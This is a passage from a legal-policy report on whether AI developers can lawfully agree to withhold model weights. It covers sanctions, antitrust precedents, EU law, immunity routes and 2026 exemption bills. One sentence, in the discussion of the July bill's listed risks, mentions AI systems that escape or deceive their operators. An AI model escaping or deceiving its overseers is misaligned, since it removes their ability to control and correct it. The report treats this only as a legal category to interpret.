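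| Sanction | Company that mainly sells hosted access | Company that mainly publishes weights | Company close to bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of certification | Severe, since customers may leave | Mild, unless hosts and investors also require it | Mild |
| Fine after publication | Moderate | Moderate, if a court can collect it | Almost none |
| Loss of a bond | Moderate | Severe | Severe for creditors, mild for managers |
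| Ban on responsible individuals | Severe for them | Severe for them | Severe for them |

The threat of losing certification most deters the companies that are least likely to publish their weights anyway. The bond works better on open-weight developers, but only if they post it before they have a model worth more than the bond. Even then, managers of a failing company might publish its best model in a last attempt to get attention, because the forfeited money would otherwise go to creditors. This is a reason to punish individuals too. FINRA does this, barring dozens of individuals for every firm it expels. An executive who signed a false test report or approved a release without a certificate could lose the right to work for any certified developer.

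These penalties would not deter a developer that publishes on principle or on its government's instructions. Non-members matter even more than they do in DNA synthesis, where a supplier that does not screen orders must still fill each dangerous one separately, because anyone can copy published weights. In the earlier example of ten developers, bonds that raised each member's yearly reliability from 95% to 99% would raise the chance that all ten comply from about 60% to about 90%. But one capable outsider with an even chance of publishing would cut the chance of a year without a release to about 45%.

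### How far a private body can go

American courts limit the regulatory power Congress may give private organisations. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a government actor must generally supervise a private body that performs a regulatory role under a statute, according to National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024).

FINRA sanctioned the brokerage Alpine Securities, then expelled it for violating the sanctions order, with immediate effect and before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way until the SEC had fully reviewed the case or the time to request a review had run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The judges agreed on this point but split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports.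 They found that expulsion threatened irreparable harm because it effectively excludes a company from the industry, as the law firm WSHB explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

The same month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the charges and a federal agency has the final say. Lower courts have disagreed about whether a private authority can police horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission, and the justices sent those cases back to be reconsidered in light of that ruling.

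A release body could probably meet these limits if a federal agency approved its capability threshold and reviewed its decisions before any severe penalty became final. Temporary holds on publication are easier to defend than expulsion, because a developer that wins its review can still publish later. But the review would have to be fast, or rivals and officials could delay a harmless model for a year by failing to act.

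Free speech may be a harder obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It remains unsettled whether model weights deserve the same protection, and American courts are strictest with restrictions like a rule that forbids publication without a certificate. A private agreement with no statute behind it would avoid most of these constitutional questions, but its members would then face antitrust scrutiny for jointly keeping products off the market.

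## How antitrust law treats an agreement to withhold

American antitrust law applies to competitors who promise one another to keep a product off the market, even if they have good reasons. Their legal risk depends on whether a court finds that they had an agreement and whether the court allows them to justify it.

### The two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. According to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*, the main issues in these cases are usually whether an agreement exists and which of two tests applies to it.

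Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without considering the reasons for it. The rule covers price fixing, dividing up markets and, ordinarily, limits on output. Judges have seen so many of these agreements harm customers that they no longer examine each one.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, which usually means showing that its members have market power. The defendants can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

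The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, though only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A private plaintiff who wins gets three times the loss and can collect all of it from any one member of the conspiracy. In the earlier example, a closed developer's income rose from 20 to 26 when its open-weight rival withheld its best model. If the extra 6 came entirely from higher prices, customers could claim 18. The developer would then expect to lose money on the pact if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in three.

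### Output limits and the safety defence

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged a limit that the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had placed on how many football games each college could televise. The Supreme Court said such limits would ordinarily be illegal per se, but it used the rule of reason because sports leagues need some joint rules to exist. It then struck down the limit, which had raised prices and reduced the number of televised games.

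*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. AI developers could not rely on the exception for sports leagues, because a company can build a model without an agreement with its rivals. They could instead argue that a pact on model weights is too unfamiliar for courts to condemn without a closer look.

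Safety might not count as a justification for an agreement to withhold model weights. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended a rule against discussing fees with clients until they had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

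A withholding pact is narrower than the engineers' rule, which helps its defense. It would restrict only models that had failed a test, whereas the society banned early price competition on every project, safe or not. Felstead suggests that a court might also be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. This argument seems weaker, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

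In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C. who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held this boycott illegal per se, although it was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the higher ones had improved legal representation. It also rejected a free speech defence, because the lawyers stood to profit from the boycott.

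Developers in a withholding pact would not be demanding higher fees, unlike the lawyers who boycotted in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*. But if closed developers agreed with an open-weight rival to withhold weights until Congress passed a safety law, the closed developers would profit in the meantime from not having to compete with the rival's open models. A court might see some resemblance to the lawyers' boycott.

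### Safety standards and the car makers' decree

Courts are more lenient toward private safety standards, as long as competitors who would benefit do not control them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic pipes for electrical wiring wanted its product approved in an influential electrical code. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million before the damages were tripled, and the Supreme Court held that the steel makers' campaign was not lobbying protected from antitrust liability.

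The Supreme Court observed that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, sell or buy certain products. Courts still judge such standards under the rule of reason if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a stake in the outcome from biasing them. The Court added that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than the agreement itself.

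Closed developers would be in the steel makers' position if they wrote a standard that excluded downloadable models. Having outsiders set and interpret the threshold, as proposed earlier, would therefore help legally as well as practically.

Competitors can also break the law by agreeing on how fast to introduce a technology. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 the companies had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, so that none would get ahead of the others. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, barred them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls and required them to license existing patents without royalties.

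The settlement did not decide any point of law, and the companies were accused of holding back a protection, whereas AI developers in a withholding pact would be withholding something dangerous. But a badly drafted pact could also hold back protections. If it banned publication whatever safeguards a developer had built, members would have little reason to invent safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A pact that required each finished model to be tested, and let the developer publish if the model passed, would keep that incentive.

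### Acting alike without agreeing

This law applies only if there is an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the subscribers had described only parallel conduct. Each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, so the subscribers had to allege facts that pointed to an agreement.

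This rule protects closed developers better than open-weight ones, since each closed developer has an obvious commercial reason to keep its weights private. Courts look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than coincidence, such as conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. If Meta, Mistral and Z.AI all stopped publishing at the same capability level in the same month, a plaintiff could point out that each had given up its users without an obvious reason of its own. Each company would need records showing that its own test results led to its decision.

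### What a pact on weights would restrain

Developers would probably first point out in their defence that they still sold every model through an API. This helps them only if the judge accepts that the restraint is milder than an output limit.

A plaintiff would argue that an agreement to withhold weights is a limit on output. The number of downloadable models above the threshold falls to zero, and hospitals or banks that cannot send their data away may have no use for the hosted version. *NCAA* supports the plaintiff, because the Court treated the limit on broadcasts as a limit on output even though the colleges still played their games and sold tickets. The NCAA also argued that the limit protected ticket sales, but the Court replied that competitors may not shelter one product from another that customers might prefer. Closed developers would face the same reply if their emails showed that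 they wanted to protect API revenue.

Developers might instead describe the pact as a limit on one form of distribution. A company acting alone can usually choose how to sell its product, but competitors choosing together have less freedom. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists still treated patients but jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, which wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said this protected patients from bad decisions by insurers. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason and ruled against them, partly because the agreement withheld something customers wanted. This may be the closest precedent, because some customers want a downloadable copy of a model as part of the product.

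The most favourable description of the agreement would be a safety standard. For that description to hold, an independent body would have to set the threshold and publish the test, any developer would have to be able to take part, and developers would have to be free to release any model that passed.

A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a pact built this way, because the arrangement is new and the models stay on sale. If three closed developers wrote a flat ban themselves, there would be a serious risk that a court would apply the per se rule. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed agreements to slow AI development, calls the choice between the two tests "outcome-determinative" for such agreements. It thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict production.

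Reaching the rule of reason may help the defendants less than it seems. Under *Professional Engineers*, they would still have to show a benefit to competition, and fewer attacks on the public may not qualify. They could argue that a disaster caused by one company's weights would destroy trust in every company's models, so the pact protects demand for AI. *United States v. Brown University* (1993) is a more hopeful precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court ordered a fuller review of an agreement among elite universities on financial aid, including the agreement's social benefits. But the case involved charities that gave money away, while AI companies are plainly commercial.

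Under the rule of reason, a pact also carries more legal risk the more effective it is. A plaintiff may fail to prove harm if strong open-weight developers stay outside the pact and keep publishing, because customers then have substitutes. If every capable developer joins, the pact works, and the harm to customers who want weights is easy to prove.

### Coordinated pausing and its four versions

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme with many of the same legal problems in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It restricts both development and release, as Felstead describes it, and works as follows:

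1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

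The third step creates most of the antitrust problem, because one company's test result stops another company's product. A pact on weights could omit that step. If each model has to pass an absolute test before its developer can publish its weights, a rival's failure need not affect anyone else. The pact would also not restrict training or sales.

Alaga and Schuett propose four ways to organise a pause. Under voluntary pausing, each company decides for itself while facing public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, companies contract with one another to pause. With a mutual auditor, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside tester. Under the fourth, the law requires companies to pause.

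Felstead finds little antitrust risk in the first and none in the last, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He considers the agreement to pause the riskiest, and the auditor version easier to defend, though it still carries antitrust risk.

### Three draft clauses

The first three versions translate into clauses on weights, in order of increasing risk.

| Draft clause | Agreement among competitors? | Likely treatment |
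|---|---|---|
| "We will not publish the weights of any model that our own tests place above our threshold." | No, if each company decides alone | Outside section 1 |
| "We will submit each model to the auditor, and will not publish its weights if the auditor finds it above the auditor's threshold." | Not on paper, but a court could infer one | Probably the rule of reason |
| "No party will publish the weights of a model above the common threshold. A party that does so forfeits its bond." | Yes | Rule of reason at best, per se rule at worst |

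**Each company announces its own line.** Every developer could lawfully adopt the first clause, even with the same threshold, if each had its own reasons. The risk comes from what else the companies tell one another. Felstead's example is OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting would presumably need the rival's consent, and OpenAI wrote that it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". At that point, the company's policy could become an agreement to limit output.

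Conditional promises also carry legal risk. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, under a separate law on unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to signal a truce on prices to the company's only rival. Valassis settled. A developer that wrote "we will withhold our weights if our competitors do" would take a similar risk, though it would be proposing a safety measure rather than a price rise.

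A company could avoid this by making its promise unconditional and giving its own reasons. But developers in an assurance game want to know that others will withhold too. Public announcements give them some assurance, as in the 2020 facial recognition halt, but each company can still change its mind.

**Each company contracts with an auditor.** The second clause gives rivals more assurance because an outsider applies the same test to everyone. But separate contracts with one central party can amount to an agreement among the rivals. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors and named all eight on each letter. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demands, and they went along. The Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed, without proof that they had spoken to one another.

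The auditor's contracts would therefore look safer if none depended on how many rivals had signed, and if a developer would plausibly want the audit anyway, perhaps for its insurers or customers. Felstead thinks independent, objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion would help an argument for the rule of reason. The threshold should also be absolute, because under a marginal threshold a rival's release changes what each company may publish, which makes the contracts depend on one another again.

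**All sign a mutual ban.** The third clause is a written agreement among the companies to limit what they supply, so nobody needs to infer one. Felstead warns that such a pausing agreement could be condemned as a naked output restriction. Penalties would expose the agreement to the stricter scrutiny that the Court mentioned in *Allied Tube*.

Paying an open-weight developer would make joining more attractive, but it would also make the agreement much harder to defend in court, perhaps impossible. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one provider of bar exam courses withdrew from Georgia in return for a fee per student and a share of the other provider's revenue there. The Supreme Court held the deal illegal on its face. The earlier proposal to compensate open-weight developers with a share of API revenue looks similar.

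### How a working pact proves the case against it

Felstead points out that the features that might make a pause effective are the ones that establish an agreement among competitors and its terms. The same applies to weights:

| Feature | Why the pact needs it | What a plaintiff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | Members must withhold the same models | Show that rivals decided together what to supply |
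| Notice of test results | Members need to know who is over the line | Show that rivals exchanged sensitive product information |
| Verification | Members will not rely on one another's word | Show that rivals monitored one another |
| Bond or fine | A promise without a cost may not hold | Show that each member gave up its freedom to publish |
| Short deadline for disputes | Delay would hurt the developer | Produce a written record of each withheld model |

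If developers are going to sign a mutual ban at all, publishing it seems better than keeping it secret. By publishing it, they would concede that an agreement exists but could still defend its terms. If they kept it secret, they could not show the public that they were complying, and the pact would look more like a cartel once somebody found it.

Felstead notes that a company that joined a withholding agreement would face years of litigation with triple damages at stake, follow-on class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, whom federal enforcement decisions do not bind. That prospect can deter a developer even if it would eventually win. An existing statute on research joint ventures offers some protection, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members distribute their products, as a withholding agreement does.

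### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit is already testing how much coordination counts as an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. They accuse the companies of violating section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

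The case rests largely on the public support that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day he published it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the employees' petition in July.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs also cite public statements about antitrust and the safety talks as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the day after that OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and write that the agreement was "proposed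 in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not oppose the companies asking the government for regulation. That concession is sensible, because American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

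The public statements distinguish this case from *Twombly*, where the plaintiffs relied on parallel conduct alone. A proposal addressed to a whole industry, followed by acceptances on the same day, somewhat resembles the letters in *Interstate Circuit*. But the film distributors in that case accepted specific terms and then carried them out. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed an essay that set no limit or date for slowing down, and a court could conclude that they had merely agreed with an opinion. Amodei's request for a waiver could also help either side, since it suggests that he thought a binding arrangement was still to come.

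Proving a loss may be harder still. The plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement, too soon for any slowdown to have had much effect on a monthly subscription. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models in November. Felstead, citing a Justice Department manual, notes that in a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it out. But private plaintiffs seeking damages must show that they were harmed, which here means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

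In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had restrained OpenAI and so inflated the price of ChatGPT, according to the *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025). MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025) quotes the defence as saying that the theory was conclusory and made "no economic sense". In September 2026, apparently in the same case, a judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports. The result is only a loose guide to a claim against four rivals, because the alleged restraint was a contract between two partners.

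SpaceXAI has tried to separate itself from the joint case and to invoke arbitration. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October, in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, that the plaintiffs had opposed both attempts. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had denied the request to separate. News searches up to early December found no ruling on dismissing the case.

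The suit does not concern model weights, but a ruling on dismissal would matter to anyone drafting a withholding pact. If the judge accepts public endorsements as evidence of an agreement, developers that announce matching thresholds soon after one another will have to be more careful about how they refer to their rivals. A dismissal for lack of definite terms would be less reassuring, because a useful pact on weights would have very definite terms.

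### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements and looser "concerted practices" among companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit production or technical development. This prohibition is similar to the American one, though European law has no per se rule in the American sense. An agreement whose object is to restrict competition is unlawful without proof of its effects, and an agreement not to publish weights could easily fall into that class.

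The European Commission applied this to a technology pact in 2021, when it found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. As in the American case of 1969, the companies had held back technology that would have protected the public.

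Unlike American law, Article 101 has a written exemption for agreements that meet four conditions. An agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. The EU also exempts some joint research agreements as a group. The regulation Felstead quotes is based on the expectation that consumers will gain from new or better products that arrive sooner, which is of little help to an agreement that withholds models.

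The washing machine makers' agreement is a more useful precedent because it took products off the market for the public good, as a withholding pact would, and its members were competitors with over 90% of European sales. They agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines, and the European Commission exempted the agreement around 2000. The Commission counted both buyers' lower electricity bills and reduced pollution for everyone else as benefits.

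An agreement to withhold weights would be harder to justify. Buyers of efficient washing machines saved money, but users who lose access to downloadable models would benefit mainly as members of the public, through a lower risk of attacks. However, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors count collective environmental benefits when the consumers concerned largely share in them, so a similar argument about security is possible.

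The companies would also have to show that the agreement was indispensable. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission might argue that the Act is enough. The companies could answer that none of them wants to be the only one to withhold. The guidelines recognise a similar problem for environmental agreements, where the first company to act may be at a disadvantage, so European law leaves more room for the reasoning behind a pact than *Professional Engineers* does.

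Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions. If they wrongly conclude that it does, the agreement is void and the Commission can fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

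## Antitrust immunity granted by government

Governments can remove some of the antitrust risk. A legislature can exempt defined conduct from antitrust law, which protects companies even from private lawsuits. An enforcement agency can publish a safe harbor or other guidance, which mainly indicates when that agency does not expect to sue. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, according to an October 2026 analysis on Mondaq, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

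American law already offers at least five routes. Only the first could plausibly cover a mutual ban on publishing weights.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, lets competitors cooperate under government supervision. It works in four steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence and invites companies to consult.
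2. The companies and a sponsoring agency draft a voluntary agreement.
3. The Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and that companies could not achieve it without one.
4. The companies carry out the agreement, usually through more detailed "plans of action", while officials monitor their meetings.

A company that keeps to the terms of an agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal law and similar state laws. It has to prove that it kept to the terms, and it loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. An agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it.

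The government used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then drew up an agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies, which took effect on 17 August. The first plan of action, on protective equipment, followed in December, so companies had no plan to carry out until almost nine months after the declaration. Plans for test kits, drugs, devices and medical gases came in 2021.

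That would be slow for AI, since Mozilla found that the best open models trail closed ones by about four months. The government could shorten the delay by signing a general agreement in advance and adding a plan of action when a model approaches the threshold.

The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a capability threshold based on cyberattacks would fit fairly easily. The pandemic agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, whereas a withholding pact would keep a product from customers. Section 708 does not rule out such a pact, but the Attorney General would have to explain why developers could not withhold their weights individually. One possible explanation is the assurance game, in which developers that would each withhold if the others did may all publish because they have no common promise.

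A drawback of Section 708 is that nothing happens unless the president wants to use it. The current administration has used it for nuclear fuel. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies on fuel supply.

### Research ventures and cyber threats

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss instead of three times that amount, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Developers could use the act to build a common test for dangerous capabilities, but not to agree to withhold weights, because it excludes agreements that restrict output.

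Since 2004 the act has also covered organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. The act might therefore give some protection to an independent body that set the capability threshold, but it would not protect the developers that followed it.

Felstead suggests that Congress amend the act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. In the earlier example, a closed developer gained 6 from higher prices and could owe customers 18. Under the amended act it would owe single damages of 6, so even a developer certain to lose in court would only give back its gain, apart from legal costs. This would lower the legal risk of joining a sham pact as well as an honest one, so Congress would need to define risk reduction tightly.

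The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting companies from antitrust liability when they exchange technical signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one. A developer might use it to warn rivals that hackers were misusing a published model. The exemption would not cover a pact to withhold weights, because such a pact is not threat information.

The 2015 law may not be dependable either. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later for a short period. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that political objections were among the obstacles to a long-term renewal, and that a bipartisan draft AI bill would extend the law to fiscal 2035. News searches up to early December found no long-term renewal, and the law's current status is uncertain.

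### Business review letters and agency guidance

A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department replies with a business review letter stating its present intentions. It can change its mind later, and the letter does not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. The reply usually takes months, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article on the legal site Just Security.

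The department can work faster. In March 2020 it and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised to answer pandemic health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, said in September 2026 that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".

A letter would be an inexpensive way for developers to find out how the department views a pact before they sign it. To request one, they would have to write down specific terms, which none of the companies discussing common limits has yet published. The version most likely to get a favorable response is probably the one described earlier, in which each developer contracts separately with an outside auditor.

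Guidelines apply to whole classes of arrangement. The Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors in 2000. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* recounts that these included two "safety zones". Under the first, the agencies generally presumed that a collaboration subject to the rule of reason did no harm if its members together held at most 20% of each affected market. The second covered joint research if at least three independent rivals were equipped and motivated to do similar research.

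The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. Bringing back the 20% rule would hardly help a withholding pact, because the pact works only if nearly every capable developer joins, and those developers together almost certainly hold far more than 20% of the market.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The agencies had not indicated whether or when they would issue new guidelines, according to *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) from the law firm Winston & Strawn.

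In one reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked for a safe harbor for collaboration on AI safety and security. It also quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would exclude naked agreements on output from any safe harbor. Guidance along those lines would protect developers that share test results, but not those that sign a flat ban on publishing weights.

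Public sources up to early December show no new guidelines. The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety in September.

| Route | Who grants it | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Would it cover a pact on weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 | The president, with findings by the Attorney General | Conduct under an approved agreement | Anything outside the terms, and foreign cases | Possibly |
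| Research act of 1984 | Congress | Joint research and testing | Actual damages, and all output limits | Only the common test |
| Cybersecurity act of 2015 | Congress | Exchange of cyber threat information | Everything beyond that exchange | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The arrangement described in the request | Private and state suits, or a change of mind | Only as a forecast |
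| Joint guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Whatever classes of collaboration they list | Private and state suits | Unlikely |

### The exemption bills of 2026

In September, Amodei requested a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned the request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

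Members of Congress had drafted legislation before either report. In June, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence policy bill. On 23 July, he and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a standalone bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) the same day.

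The June and July texts look alike but differ on points that matter for a pact:

| | Latta's amendment, June | Schiff and Banks's bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for limiting release | Coordinating or "enter[ing] into agreements" to limit release |
| Prior notice | To the Attorney General and the FTC | To the head of the Antitrust Division |
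| How the government can intervene | Either agency may determine that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition | The Attorney General must go to court and show a violation or a likely overall increase in AI security risk |

On a strict reading, the June text protects only the talks, while the July text also protects the agreement. Neither text would stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the companies would then have to prove they qualified for the exemption.

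The July bill covers agreements "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI, which would naturally include agreements to withhold weights, though the bill does not mention open-weight models. One of the six kinds of risk that can justify an agreement is AI's potential to substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon. This is close to the capability thresholds that developers already use.

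Another listed risk is AI's potential to reduce a developer's ability to control, restrict or disable it, where the developer has the authority to do so. This is broader than a pact needs, because publishing weights reduces that ability for every model, including harmless ones. Competing developers might therefore claim the exemption for a ban on all open-weight releases, though a court would more likely read the passage as covering systems that escape or deceive their operators. Congress could settle the matter by requiring any agreement on weights to be based on a tested capability threshold.

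Companies would also have to prove that they acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing these risks, with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other purpose. An open-weight developer that gave up revenue could show this easily, but a closed developer would find it harder because it profits when a rival withholds its weights. Compensating an open-weight developer might persuade it to join, but the bill would probably not protect such payments because they would look commercial.

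Under the bill, companies would notify the Justice Department of the risk and the scope of the restriction, and could then begin immediately without approval. The bill sets no expiry date and requires no finding that a less restrictive agreement would fail. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers who rely on open models might never learn why a model had not been released, and outsiders could not check whether the members were keeping their promise. Section 708 requires more of the government, but its safeguards are much better suited to an agreement that keeps products off the market.

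Another gap is that the bill's ban on using the exemption for price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to information sharing, although the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists it as a general limit. The drafters may have left the ban out for agreements to limit releases because these would be hard to distinguish from boycotts. The "exclusive purpose" test would have to catch abuses of such agreements instead.

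People who helped develop the proposal wrote the Just Security article, which argues that these safeguards are strict enough to make abuse highly unlikely. Its main argument for a law is that companies need to cooperate to counter distillation. If several American companies have similar new models, each can slow copying by restricting early access, but a copier needs access to only one of them. The companies would have to restrict access together, which might be illegal per se. Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. This is good evidence that such concerns are blocking some cooperation, but weaker evidence that immunity would lead to a pact on weights, which also faces commercial obstacles.

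The bill's supporters include Google and Encode AI, an advocacy group. AIP's science policy tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no Senate action beyond the bill's introduction.

The defence bill offered a faster route because Congress passes one every year. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In September, Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption did not survive, but public sources do not establish what happened to it or to Latta's amendment, and the senators'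 text has not become public.

### Whether developers need an exemption

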